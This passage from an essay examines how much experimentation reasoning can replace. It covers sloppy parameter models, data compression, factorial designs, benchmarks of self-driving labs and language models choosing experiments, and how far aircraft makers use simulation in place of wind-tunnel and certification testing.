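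Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, introduce the idea with a model that has two parameters:

y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

It could describe two radioactive substances that decay at different rates while an instrument records only their combined radiation. Suppose a is 1.0 per hour and b is 1.2 per hour, and the instrument takes three readings:

| Time t (hours) | Reading y | ∂y/∂a | ∂y/∂b |
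|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | −0.303 | −0.274 |
| 1 | 0.669 | −0.368 | −0.301 |
| 2 | 0.226 | −0.271 | −0.181 |

The last two columns are nearly proportional, so a small increase in a changes the readings in almost the same way as a small increase in b. Taking σ = 1 for simplicity, multiplying the columns and adding gives

g_aa = 0.3006, g_bb = 0.1989, g_ab = 0.2431

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.498 and 0.00137, which differ by a factor of about 364. The stiff combination of the two rates is roughly 0.78a + 0.63b, and the sloppy one is roughly 0.63a − 0.78b, which is close to their difference. If each reading is accurate to 0.001, the data determine the stiff combination to within 0.0014 but the sloppy one only to within 0.027. Measuring the sloppy combination as precisely as the stiff one would take about 364 times as many readings.

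For many purposes, the difference between the rates doesn't matter. A simpler model in which both substances decay at 1.095 per hour reproduces all three readings to within about 0.002. It also predicts a reading of 0.387 after an hour and a half, when the true value is 0.388.

With more parameters, the eigenvalues usually spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each combination matters less than the one before by about the same factor. With ten parameters and a factor of ten, measuring the last combination would take a billion times as much data as measuring the first. There is no clear boundary between combinations that matter and ones that don't, though experiment designers often hope for one when they assume that only a few factors have large effects.

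The spread of eigenvalues partly depends on how the modeller writes the parameters. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, point out that changing one rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues but none of the predictions. A sounder test measures the width, in each direction, of the set of all predictions the model can make. In the sloppy models that researchers have examined, these widths also fall by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. Quinn and colleagues call the resulting shape a hyperribbon, because a ribbon is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick.

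### How sloppiness appears at large scales

Machta and colleagues applied the Fisher information matrix to two systems whose simple large-scale laws physicists already understood. One was diffusion, which they modeled with particles on a line of sites. At each step, a particle stays put or jumps up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters give the probabilities of these moves. An observer who sees the particles after one step can measure all seven equally well. After several steps, the matrix's eigenvalues have spread over many orders of magnitude. The combinations of parameters that matter most are the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and the diffusion constant, which sets how fast they spread. Combinations that affect only finer details of the particles' distribution become increasingly hard to measure.

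If all seven moves are equally likely, a particle is typically 20 sites from its starting point after 100 steps. A particle that always jumps exactly two sites, left or right at random, also typically ends up 20 sites away. Someone who sees only the width of the cloud cannot tell these rules apart, but can still predict how the cloud will spread. Machta and colleagues note that a diffusion measurement cannot reveal the bond angle of a water molecule, and that describing diffusion in water does not require it.

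The other system was the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. They gave it 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and the rest for the forces between atoms at various short distances. They simulated a grid of 64 by 64 atoms at the critical point and calculated how much an observer could learn from seeing only half the atoms, a quarter, and so on. The eigenvalues for two combinations of parameters, which correspond to temperature and magnetic field, hardly changed, while the others shrank at every stage. These two combinations are the ones classed as relevant in renormalization theory.

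Both models were sloppy only when observed at a large scale, not when the observer could see every atom or every step. Machta and colleagues trace this simplicity to the ratio between the scale of the parts and the scale of the measurements. They add that researchers in many other fields cannot separate the scales so clearly. Models in those fields may still be sloppy, but physicists' methods for deriving a simpler law do not carry over directly.

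### Seventeen models of living cells

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) tested 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms, with from about ten to more than two hundred parameters each. The researchers calculated how much varying the logarithms of the parameters, which avoids the problem with units, altered the levels of all the molecules in each model over time. Every model was sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest combination of parameters could vary more than a thousand times as much as the stiffest for the same effect on the model's behaviour.

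They then imagined fitting each model to very good data, with 100 times as many measurements as parameters and a 10% error in each measurement. In most of the models, many individual parameters would still have been uncertain by more than 100%.

One of the models had already shown that this need not matter. Kevin Brown and colleagues had fitted a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, using only 68 data points from 14 experiments. Although every parameter was uncertain by a factor of more than 50, the model still gave a precise prediction of how the activity of a protein called ERK would change over time if a drug blocked one branch of the network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about such interventions.

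Gutenkunst and colleagues asked how well someone could make the ERK prediction by measuring the parts of the network individually. Only 24 of the parameters affect it. To match the precision of the fitted model, a researcher would have to measure all 24 to within 25%, and even one such measurement in a living cell would have been difficult. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if the researcher measured the other 23 precisely.

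I think this is the most useful result in the literature on sloppy models for the dispute about experiments. A single gap in a library of reaction rates could spoil a reasoner's calculation of the cell's behaviour. Fourteen experiments on whole cells did better because they measured the few combinations of rates that mattered. This strongly supports the claim that a reasoner can manage with fewer experiments, but not that it can do without them.

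### Why smooth predictions make models sloppy

The pattern arises because smoothness limits how much predictions can vary. If a curve is smooth and its height is known at one, two and three o'clock, its height at half past one can vary only a little, whatever mechanism produced the curve. Each further measurement narrows the remaining possibilities by roughly the same factor. Quinn and colleagues describe a rigorous version of this argument for a widely used class of models fitted by least squares, provided that the predictions are smooth enough. Such a model with dozens of adjustable parameters can produce little more variety in its predictions than one with a few.

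By the same argument, sloppiness does not help with predictions far outside the data. Transtrum and colleagues compare a sloppy model to a way of interpolating between observations. It is easy to fill in the curve between one and three o'clock, but hard to predict its height at midnight. The argument also does not cover predictions that can jump suddenly, such as whether a blade breaks. It applies to models as much as to nature, so finding that 17 models are sloppy does not show that they are right. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fit and predict well even when it lacks an important mechanism.

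### When somebody changes one part

In the example of the two radioactive substances, the simple model with one decay rate predicts the total after two hours to within 1%. If somebody removes the faster-decaying substance at the start, the true reading after two hours is e^(−2.0) = 0.135, but the simple model gives e^(−2.19) = 0.112, which is 17% too low. The difference between the two rates hardly affects the total until somebody acts on one substance alone.

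A drug does something similar when it blocks a single protein. Such predictions can still be precise, as the ERK prediction was for a drug. According to Transtrum and colleagues, a successful prediction must depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. A reasoner can check this within the model by trying many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well and seeing whether they give the same prediction for the intervention. If the predictions differ, an experiment is necessary, and the reasoner has a good idea of which one. For the two substances, it would be to measure each separately. Three readings of each, with the same errors as before, reduce the ratio between the eigenvalues from 364 to about 1.5.

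The check cannot reveal what the model leaves out. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) found in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that choosing new experiments to complement the old ones can make omitted details relevant, so that the model no longer fits the data. The calculation that picks the most informative experiment relies on the model being right, but that experiment may be informative mainly because it shows that the model is wrong.

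The metallurgist's turbine blade has further difficulties. A crack usually starts at the worst flaw, so the blade's average properties are a poor guide to when it will appear. The scales are not well separated either, because forces acting across the whole blade break bonds between individual atoms at the crack's tip. There is a law with few variables even here. In the early 1960s, Paul Paris and colleagues found that in many metals a growing crack lengthens in each loading cycle by about

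C × (ΔK)^m

where ΔK is the range of stress intensity at the tip. If m is 3, doubling ΔK makes the crack grow eight times as fast. This one formula covers cracks of many lengths under many different loads, which saves a great deal of testing. But C and m vary from alloy to alloy, and engineers find them by growing cracks in samples of each.

### Whether data can be compressed at all

In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), McAllister rejects the idea that scientific laws compress data. Each measurement depends partly on disturbances such as friction, vibration and impurities, which follow no pattern. McAllister concludes that a set of raw measurements is incompressible, and that laws pick out patterns that the data show with a certain amount of noise.

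*Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019) describes the debate that followed. One of McAllister's examples is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, which agreed with Balmer's data to one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this an impressive achievement but not a compression, because the formula does not reproduce the measurements exactly. Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied in 2005 that a message can state the pattern first and then list how far each measurement departs from it. If the whole message is shorter than the original list of measurements, it has compressed the data without loss. They pointed to dozens if not hundreds of papers that apply this method to data in medicine, economics, the study of proteins and other fields.

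To apply the method to Balmer's formula, suppose somebody records a thousand wavelengths to seven digits, which takes about 23 bits each. If the formula is accurate to within one part in 40,000, the difference between each measurement and its predicted value has only about 500 possible values, so recording it takes 9 bits. The message shrinks from about 23,000 bits to about 9,000, plus the short formula and a few bits per measurement to identify the spectral line.

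McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that this is a different kind of compression, and that it saves nothing on an infinite set of data because the list of departures is also infinite. Wheeler replies that nobody has established that the universe contains infinite data, and that a law may need a long list of extra facts to work with. A simpler answer is that 9 bits per measurement is less than 23, however long the list is.

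The two sides largely agree on the facts. McAllister accepts that data contain patterns, and the critics accept that the noise remains. Chibbaro and Vulpiani, who partly agree with McAllister, separate the issues with the example of light bending as it enters glass. If an experimenter chooses the angles of the incoming rays at random, nobody can compress the list of angles. But anyone who has the list can calculate the angles of the bent rays from a one-line law. In the terms of Charles Alexandre Bédard's lecture notes, the second list has low complexity given the first. An engineer who wants to skip an experiment needs only this kind of compression, because the engineer chooses the conditions and wants to know the result.

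McAllister points out that the disturbances are different every time. Wheeler replies that a short program could still generate the whole universe, disturbances included, just as Rule 30 produces its irregular pattern from eight bits. This may be a good defence of a philosophical theory about what laws are, but, as Wheeler accepts, it does not help a scientist, because nobody can observe the universe from beginning to end.

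### Wigner's question

In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why mathematics describes nature so well. Newton could check the law of gravity to about 4%, Wigner noted, yet it turned out to be accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent, a precision that Newton's data did not guarantee.

Transtrum and colleagues suggest that sloppiness is the reason the universe is comprehensible. This explanation works fairly well for laws such as the diffusion equation, because a short equation can describe a system's large-scale behaviour if only a few combinations of its parameters affect that behaviour. But the argument starts from smaller parts that already obey regular laws, with locality and symmetry built in, and does not explain where those laws came from. Physicists may find that today's fundamental laws are large-scale approximations to something more complicated, but the origin of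 that would then need explaining too.

A common reply to Wigner is that scientists work on the problems where mathematics succeeds and leave the rest to others. The mathematician Richard Hamming made a version of this point in 1980, although he did not think it was enough to solve the puzzle. The reply is partly true. According to Chibbaro and Vulpiani, Wigner thought Newton's most important contribution to science was to distinguish laws from initial conditions. Physics has such short laws partly because physicists stopped trying to use them to explain initial conditions, such as the planets' starting positions and speeds.

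Selection doesn't explain the extra accuracy of Newton's law. People could have chosen gravity because a simple formula fitted it to 4%, but not because of an accuracy that nobody could then measure. Selection is a much stronger objection to treating the success of physics as a sign of what to expect from alloys or cells. Even the 17 biological models are a selected group, because each describes a process that somebody had already managed to write as equations. To estimate how common such structure is, we would need a sample of problems that people chose before they knew whether a simple law would work.

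## How many runs engineering experiments need

The nearest thing to such a sample comes from full factorial experiments. Engineers choose a few values, usually two, for each factor, such as a temperature or the amount of an ingredient, and test every combination. The results show how simple the system was, without anyone having to assume it beforehand. Xiang Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey collected 46 published experiments of this kind for *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006), in fields from chemistry to manufacturing. Some experiments measured several outcomes, so the collection contained 113 sets of responses.

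### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the metallurgist heats samples of an alloy at two temperatures for two lengths of time, then measures the average size of the metal's crystals in micrometres:

| | Short heating | Long heating |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 10 | 20 |
| High temperature | 20 | 40 |

Raising the temperature adds 10 micrometres when the heating is short and 20 when it is long. The main effect of temperature is the average of these two increases, 15 micrometres. The interaction between temperature and time is, by convention, half the difference between the two increases, 5 micrometres.

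Larger experiments also have interactions among three or more factors. Seven factors give 128 combinations, and 128 numbers describe the results completely: the overall average, 7 main effects, 21 interactions between two factors, 35 among three, and 64 among four or more. Rewriting the results this way compresses them only if most of the numbers are close to zero.

Experimenters rely on three rules of thumb about which effects matter. Sparsity means only a small share of the effects matter. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones, and so on. Heredity means an interaction seldom matters unless at least one of its factors also has a main effect that matters.

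Li, Sudarsanam and Frey found that 41% of main effects were active, meaning that they stood out from the experimental noise, compared with 11% of two-factor interactions. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction. An interaction was active 33% of the time when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% when only one did and 0.48% when neither did. *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, quotes these figures. Someone who has found the important factors therefore has a good idea of where to look for interactions.

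Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. In the metallurgist's table, each change doubles the crystal size, whatever the other setting is. If the metallurgist records the logarithm of the size instead, each change adds the same amount, and the interaction disappears.

This may account for part of the 11%. Li, in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (2006), a thesis on the same 113 data sets, found that most active two-factor interactions were synergistic. Such an interaction adds to the increase when the experimenter sets both factors to raise the response, and reduces the decrease when both are set to lower it. Effects that multiply produce this pattern. Two changes that each raise a response from 10 micrometres to 20 give 40 together, where addition would give 30. Two changes that each lower it from 40 to 20 give 10 together, where addition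 would give zero. Taking the logarithm of the response removes such an interaction, but the experimenter needs a reason to try it.

### Eight runs instead of 128

TIBCO's *Designing and Analyzing a 2(7-4) Fractional Factorial Design*, a guide to the company's statistics software, describes a cyclist testing how seven factors, each with two settings, affect a ride up a hill. At one climb a day, testing every combination would take 128 days. If only main effects matter, eight climbs are enough to estimate the eight unknowns, which are the average and the seven main effects.

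The design runs three factors, A, B and C, through all eight of their combinations. The settings of the other four come from multiplying signs, so that D is high when A and B are both high or both low. The times in the last column are invented for illustration:

| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | F = BC | G = ABC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 80 |
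| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 80 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 80 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 60 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 80 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 80 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 80 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 60 |

The cyclist estimates a factor's main effect by subtracting the average time of the four runs with that factor low from the average of the four with it high. Every other factor is high in half of each group, so its main effect cancels. Changing one factor at a time from a fixed starting point would also take eight runs, but each estimate would compare only two climbs, and it would take 32 runs to match the precision of the first design.

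The times in the table show the effect of a large interaction. In this example, A is a raised seat, B is a lower gear and D is a dynamo that powers the lights. The raised seat and the lower gear save 20 seconds together but nothing separately, and the dynamo has no effect. The average time is 70 seconds with any one of the three and 80 seconds without it. The dynamo appears to save ten seconds because its column in the table is identical to the column for the interaction between seat and gear.

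The opposite error could do more harm. If the dynamo slowed the rider by ten seconds, the interaction would cancel its effect, and the cyclist would conclude that the dynamo makes no difference. Each of the seven main effects in this design is similarly mixed up with three of the 21 two-factor interactions.

Eight more climbs with every setting reversed would separate the effect of the dynamo (D) from the interaction between A and B, because reversing both A and B leaves their product unchanged while D changes sign. The cyclist still couldn't distinguish the interaction between A and B from those between C and G or E and F. Heredity suggests A and B, because both have large main effects, but it only describes how systems usually behave. Estimating all 21 two-factor interactions separately takes at least 29 runs.

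If the shares that Li and colleagues found applied here, a seven-factor system would have about three active main effects and two active two-factor interactions. If active interactions occurred independently, the chance of having none would be 0.89^21, or about 9%. The real chance is probably higher, because they cluster around active factors. The assumption behind the eight-run design is therefore usually false. But a typical interaction is only a quarter as large as a typical main effect, so the design is still useful for finding the few factors that matter most, though it is risky to choose a final recipe from it.

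The possible saving grows quickly with the number of factors. These are the smallest numbers of runs that can determine all the unknowns:

| Factors | Every combination | Main effects and two-factor interactions | Main effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 7 | 128 | 29 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 21 |

Testing every combination of 20 factors takes nearly 5,000 times as many runs as an experiment that only allows for every two-factor interaction. With four factors, it takes less than 1.5 times as many.

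### What the experimenters already knew

Li and colleagues caution that most of their experiments had only three or four factors, so the evidence is weakest for systems with many factors, where the saving would be largest. They also note that experimenters usually varied each factor over a narrow range.

Testing factors over narrow ranges makes a system look simpler than it is. A main effect is roughly proportional to the range of its factor, while a two-factor interaction is roughly proportional to the product of both factors' ranges, so halving both ranges halves the main effects but quarters the interaction. If main effects are four times as large as interactions over the ranges in the published experiments, making the ranges four times as wide would make the two equal. This is only a rough guide, because the response may also bend or jump over wide ranges.

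A two-level experiment can't detect curvature in the response, so Weese and colleagues examined response surface experiments, which test at least three levels of each factor. They randomly sampled 134 papers published from 1990 to 2014, covering 263 responses. They found that 58% of main effects were active, about 1.4 times the earlier share, as were 21% of two-factor interactions, about 1.9 times the earlier share. They also found that 45% of quadratic effects, which measure how much the response curves as one factor changes, were active.

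One of their examples comes from an attempt to get bacteria to produce more lipase, an enzyme that breaks down fat. The experimenters varied the amounts of two salts. In the four runs at the corners of the design, activity averaged 2.7 with little sodium chloride and 2.55 with a lot, so a two-level experiment would have suggested that sodium chloride hardly mattered. The best recipe used medium amounts of both salts, which a two-level design doesn't test. Five runs with those amounts averaged 3.24.

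Weese and colleagues also recorded whether a formula with main effects, two-factor interactions and quadratic effects described each response adequately. The formula failed a standard statistical test in 89 of the 255 cases they could check, so about a third of these fairly small systems were measurably more complicated than the formula. If the measurements are precise, though, a failed test may reflect only a small error in the formula.

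The higher shares do not necessarily mean that these systems were more complicated than the ones Li and colleagues studied. At least 48 of the 134 papers reported a screening experiment, in which researchers first drop the factors that don't seem to matter, so the remaining factors are more likely to be active. Both collections also contain only published experiments, and researchers may be less likely to publish an experiment in which nothing had a clear effect.

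Li and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge shaped the results in another way. Engineers had chosen factors they expected to matter, at settings where the process worked, and some had transformed the variables to make the response simpler. A chemist who varies acidity uses pH, which is already a logarithm. An engineer who knows some fluid mechanics varies the Reynolds number, which replaces a table of interacting quantities with one curve.

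The simplicity that Li and colleagues measured is therefore partly a product of earlier reasoning and experiments. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody has yet listed the factors or found the range over which the process works. The list will probably be longer, with a larger share of factors that do nothing, which favours small screening designs. But the ranges will have to be wider and the scales will be guesses, so interactions and curved responses should be more common. An experimenter could also leave out an important factor. A reasoner who has read the whole literature on injection moulding can probably start with the eight-run design, while one working on a new kind of material would have to use some runs to learn what a specialist in an older field already knows.

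### Measured acceleration factors

A fractional design fixes all its runs in advance, whereas a self-driving laboratory, in which a robot carries out the experiments, uses earlier results to choose each one. The usual algorithm is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a smooth statistical model to the results so far, which gives a predicted result and an uncertainty for every untested setting. It then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. The robot runs that experiment, and the algorithm refits the model.

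Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how many experiments this saves. They found 33 published acceleration factors, from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They describe the result as six times faster than random sampling, but their list mixes several reference methods. Sorting it by reference gives:

| Reference method | Comparisons | Median acceleration factor | Range |
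|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Grids and other evenly spread samples | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Humans | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

No competent chemist chooses experiments at random, so the first two rows probably overstate the gain over ordinary practice. The size of the gain also depends on how good a result the researchers ask for. If a share p of all possible settings is good enough, random sampling has an even chance of finding one after n experiments, where

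(1 − p)^n = 1/2

For the best 1% of settings, n is 69, and for the best 0.1% it is 693. An algorithm that reaches both in 30 experiments has an acceleration factor of 2.3 for the top 1% and 23 for the top 0.1%.

The factor of 100, the figure that *Think Twice* supposed for a higher intelligence, comes from work on making thin palladium films. Bayesian optimisation reached in 100 steps what random sampling reached in 10,000. The researchers ran both searches on a model fitted to earlier experiments rather than in a laboratory, and most of the other comparisons also used stored results or simulations. Only seven comparisons used new physical experiments for both methods. Their median factor was higher, at 18, but three of the seven came from the same series of studies on the toughness of printed structures, and none used human experts as the reference.

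The two comparisons with humans are hard to generalise from. In one, a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10. There was little room for improvement because only one factor could be adjusted. In the other, on battery electrolytes, random sampling beat the human by a factor of 1.3, and Bayesian optimisation beat random sampling by a factor of 6. If both comparisons used the same target, Bayesian optimisation would have needed about an eighth as many experiments as the human, so using random sampling as the baseline does not always overstate the machine's advantage over people.

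Adesiji and colleagues also describe a larger contest between an optimiser and 50 expert chemists, on a chemical reaction with ten adjustable parameters. The chemists' knowledge helped them get yields 15% higher than the optimiser's over the first five experiments. But the optimiser made better use of the results. Its average was better by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it had found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists found.

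### More factors and sharper peaks

Adesiji and colleagues report that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables. This makes sense when the reference is random sampling. Suppose a good result requires every variable to be in the right quarter of its range. Random sampling then needs 11 experiments for an even chance of success with two variables, 177 with four and about 45,000 with eight. A method that learns about each variable separately would need far fewer.

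The published figures support this only weakly. The median acceleration factor is 2.5 for problems with up to three factors, 10 for those with four, and 7.4 for those with five or more. The studies differ in their targets, algorithms and reference methods as well as in the number of factors, so comparing them shows little about the effect of any one of these.

The optimiser's benefit also depends on how many experiments have been run. Its lead over random sampling, measured by the best result each had found after the same number of experiments, was usually largest at 10 to 20 experiments per factor, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four factors. Beyond that point the optimiser has little left to improve, and random sampling gradually catches up.

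In simulations with two factors, Adesiji and colleagues made the peak around the best setting progressively narrower. The number of experiments at which the optimiser's lead was largest rose in proportion to the steepness of the peak, and noise increased that number drastically when the peak was steep. Bayesian optimisation works because nearby settings give similar results. As the peak narrows, fewer of the experiments reveal anything about where it is, and the problem becomes more like a lock that gives no sign until every switch is right.

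### What knowledge of the field adds

None of these factors measures thinking alone, since even the best algorithm had to run experiments. One comparison in the review comes closer. Researchers who wanted tough printed structures gave an optimiser simulation results for how the structures deform, and it needed a tenth as many physical experiments as the same kind of optimiser starting with no information. The physics of deformation was already in textbooks, and calculating its consequences replaced most of the tests.

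Additional knowledge can also make results worse. *When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to make food packaging partly from recycled plastic. Engineers mixed four ingredients in 25 experiments over two days, and two of the mixtures were both stiff and tough enough. The researchers then tried Bayesian optimisation with the same number of experiments, and gave it 50 past records and details from the suppliers' data sheets. This turned a problem with four proportions into one with eleven variables. The first attempt found no recipe that was predicted to be likely to meet both requirements, because no past record met both. Two modified versions reached the required toughness only once each.

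When Weichert and colleagues removed the data sheets and kept only the four proportions, the optimiser proposed more acceptable mixtures than the engineers had made. The researchers didn't make these mixtures but scored them with a model fitted to the engineers' own 25 experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that the optimiser would have done better in the laboratory. Its failures with the data sheets are more informative, because the extra information was accurate as far as anyone knew, but the optimiser had too few examples to learn what most of it meant.

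Large language models offer a different form of knowledge because they were trained on much of the chemical literature. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on seven stored datasets, on subjects including proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. The models received each problem with its full chemical description, with neutral labels in place of the names, or with no chemistry at all. The chemical information was worth about one batch of experiments (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 2.58 batches), and it sometimes made the results worse. In one dataset, two models kept avoiding the best ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst.

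On average, no version of the language models matched the best statistical method, although they beat it on two of the seven datasets. Their output described a plan to explore, but most of the candidates they proposed were similar to ones they had already tried. The results suggest that these models' knowledge of the literature is of little use for choosing the next experiment, at least when the options have already been listed. The results do not measure how well a model would draw up that list, which is where an expert's knowledge may matter most.

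A test in a working laboratory gave a more favourable result. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target, defined by how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. Either Bayesian optimisation or Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic that could write and run its own analysis code, chose the mixtures. These are the numbers of experiments each needed to match the target within measurement error:

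| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | More than 4.4 |

The comparison is with an established algorithm, which is a harder test than random sampling. But each method had only one attempt at each target, and the optimiser's first 12 mixtures were random, while Claude started with five planned ones: equal parts of all the liquids, then each liquid alone. On the first two targets Claude finished 11 experiments sooner, and seven of those are due to its smaller set of starting mixtures.

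Qin and colleagues did not tell Claude that the task involved colours, so its advantage did not come from knowing about dyes. As results came in, Claude fitted them with straight lines and several standard curves that level off. A chemist who knew the task involved dyes could have started from Beer's law, by which the absorption of a dilute mixture is the sum of its dyes' contributions. The law contains a constant for each dye at each wavelength, nine in all, and no theory predicts them for three drops of grocery-store colouring in water. Each experiment gives three readings, so even this chemist would need at least three experiments to measure the constants and a fourth to make the mixture, compared with ten for Claude's quickest match.

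## Where simulation has replaced testing in aircraft, nuclear weapons and materials

After measuring nine constants, a chemist can use Beer's law to calculate the result for any further mixture of the same dyes. Some industries have been in this position for decades, with undisputed equations and large stores of old measurements. If simulation needs only known governing equations and enough past data to calibrate its approximations, it should replace tests wherever both are available.

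### Wings and wind tunnels

The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the first half of the nineteenth century, describe how air flows past a wing. Solving them in full for an airliner's wing is not feasible. The wing has a Reynolds number of around 50 million, so by Chibbaro and Vulpiani's formula a single instant of the flow takes about 2 × 10^17 numbers to describe. Programs for computational fluid dynamics (CFD) therefore usually calculate only the average flow and use a turbulence model to approximate the effect of the eddies. The model consists of a few extra equations with constants that researchers fitted to measurements of simple flows, such as air moving over a flat plate.

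Boeing has used such programs to cut the number of wings it tests in wind tunnels. That number fell from 77 for the 767, around 1980, to 11 for the 787, while the number of simulations rose about sixtyfold, according to Ball's *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008). Forrester Johnson, Edward Tinoco and Jong Yu described the same trend in a 2005 history of CFD at the company.

Dividing 77 by 11 gives an acceleration factor of 7, but Boeing's own figures suggest a factor closer to 5. Boeing (2003) counted "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767, and Boeing (2004) said that it had tested as many as 60 designs in the past and would need fewer than a dozen for the new aircraft. Simulation also accounts for only part of the gain, because Boeing's engineers applied the lessons of each wing to the next, as Ball acknowledges in the slides.

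The saving was larger for some parts of the aircraft. *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development* (Ball, 2003) includes a chart of engine housings tested in wind tunnels, which marks two later engine installations on the 777 as "CFD Only". Each wind-tunnel configuration cost $150,000.

Wind-tunnel testing declined less than the number of wings tested. The first wind-tunnel measurement is expensive because somebody has to build a precise model, but the next thousand are cheap because an operator only has to change the angle or the wind speed. Each new simulation costs nearly as much as the first. Boeing could therefore save a lot by rejecting poor wings on a computer, but it still had good reason to test the best ones thoroughly in a tunnel. Ball called the 787's wind-tunnel programme "extensive", and the slides show tunnels in nine places, from Seattle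 to Gifu in Japan.

### Where the air leaves the wing

CFD works best at cruising speed, when the air follows the wing's surface closely. On takeoff and landing, pilots extend flaps and fly at steeper angles, and the flow may separate from the surface and break into large eddies. Separation reduces lift and can stall the wing, so the designer needs to know exactly when it starts. Turbulence models are least reliable for separated flow, because it doesn't resemble the simple flows that researchers used to set the models' constants.

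According to OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Boeing researchers simulated a test wing with its flaps extended and found three different solutions for the same flight condition. Nothing in the program's output indicated which one a real wing would follow, though a wind-tunnel test could determine this.

A more accurate method calculates the larger eddies directly and models only the smaller ones. NASA (2022) found that it predicted separation better than the standard method but took 8 to 10 times as much computing. The standard calculation took about 32,000 core-hours, equivalent to 32,000 processor cores running for one hour. Ball's 2003 comparison of simulation with wind tunnels extended to more than 30,000 simulations. At 32,000 core-hours each, 30,000 standard runs would occupy a machine with 100,000 cores for about 400 days, and the more accurate ones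 would take roughly 9 to 11 years. More computing power can shorten these times, so this practical barrier isn't permanent.

### What aviation regulators accept

An airliner's manufacturer must prove to a regulator that the aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers. In the US, eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* requires evidence on how an aircraft flies to come from tests of that type of aircraft or from calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". The rule allows calculation only as an extension of tests, so existing test data are a legal condition for using it.

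Manufacturers would like simulation to replace more flight tests, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous. The journalist Keith Button describes a takeoff in April 2011 in which the crew of an experimental Gulfstream G650 deliberately slowed one engine to idle. The wing stalled just above the runway, at a smaller angle of attack than Gulfstream had estimated, and all four people aboard died. The accident is a strong reason to simulate such tests instead, but the manoeuvre involved the kind of flow that simulations predict worst. Button reports that flight tests also have errors, but smaller ones than today's simulations.

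Aircraft certification is still "fundamentally built upon physical testing", according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of Boeing, Airbus, NASA and DLR, the German aerospace centre. One exception is the antenna housing that airlines add to the top of a fuselage. Manufacturers have relied on computational fluid dynamics since the early 2000s to show that a housing won't make an approved aircraft vibrate, and regulators accept this evidence. The aircraft has already flown without the housing, so the calculation has to cover only a small change. For larger claims, the companies need a convincing way to state how wrong a simulation could be. Bekemeyer and colleagues have set other researchers a practice problem on this, with answers due in January 2027.

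Analysis has gone further for flutter, the self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing. Manufacturers show the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that an aircraft is free of flutter by analysis with supporting tests. Garcia (2026) writes in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* that solving the Navier–Stokes equations is "too heavy" for this work, and that the standard tool is a much simpler model of the airflow, which engineers correct with validated data. They also shake the aircraft on the ground to measure its vibrations, then test it in flight at gradually increasing speeds, a step Garcia calls the "last safety net".

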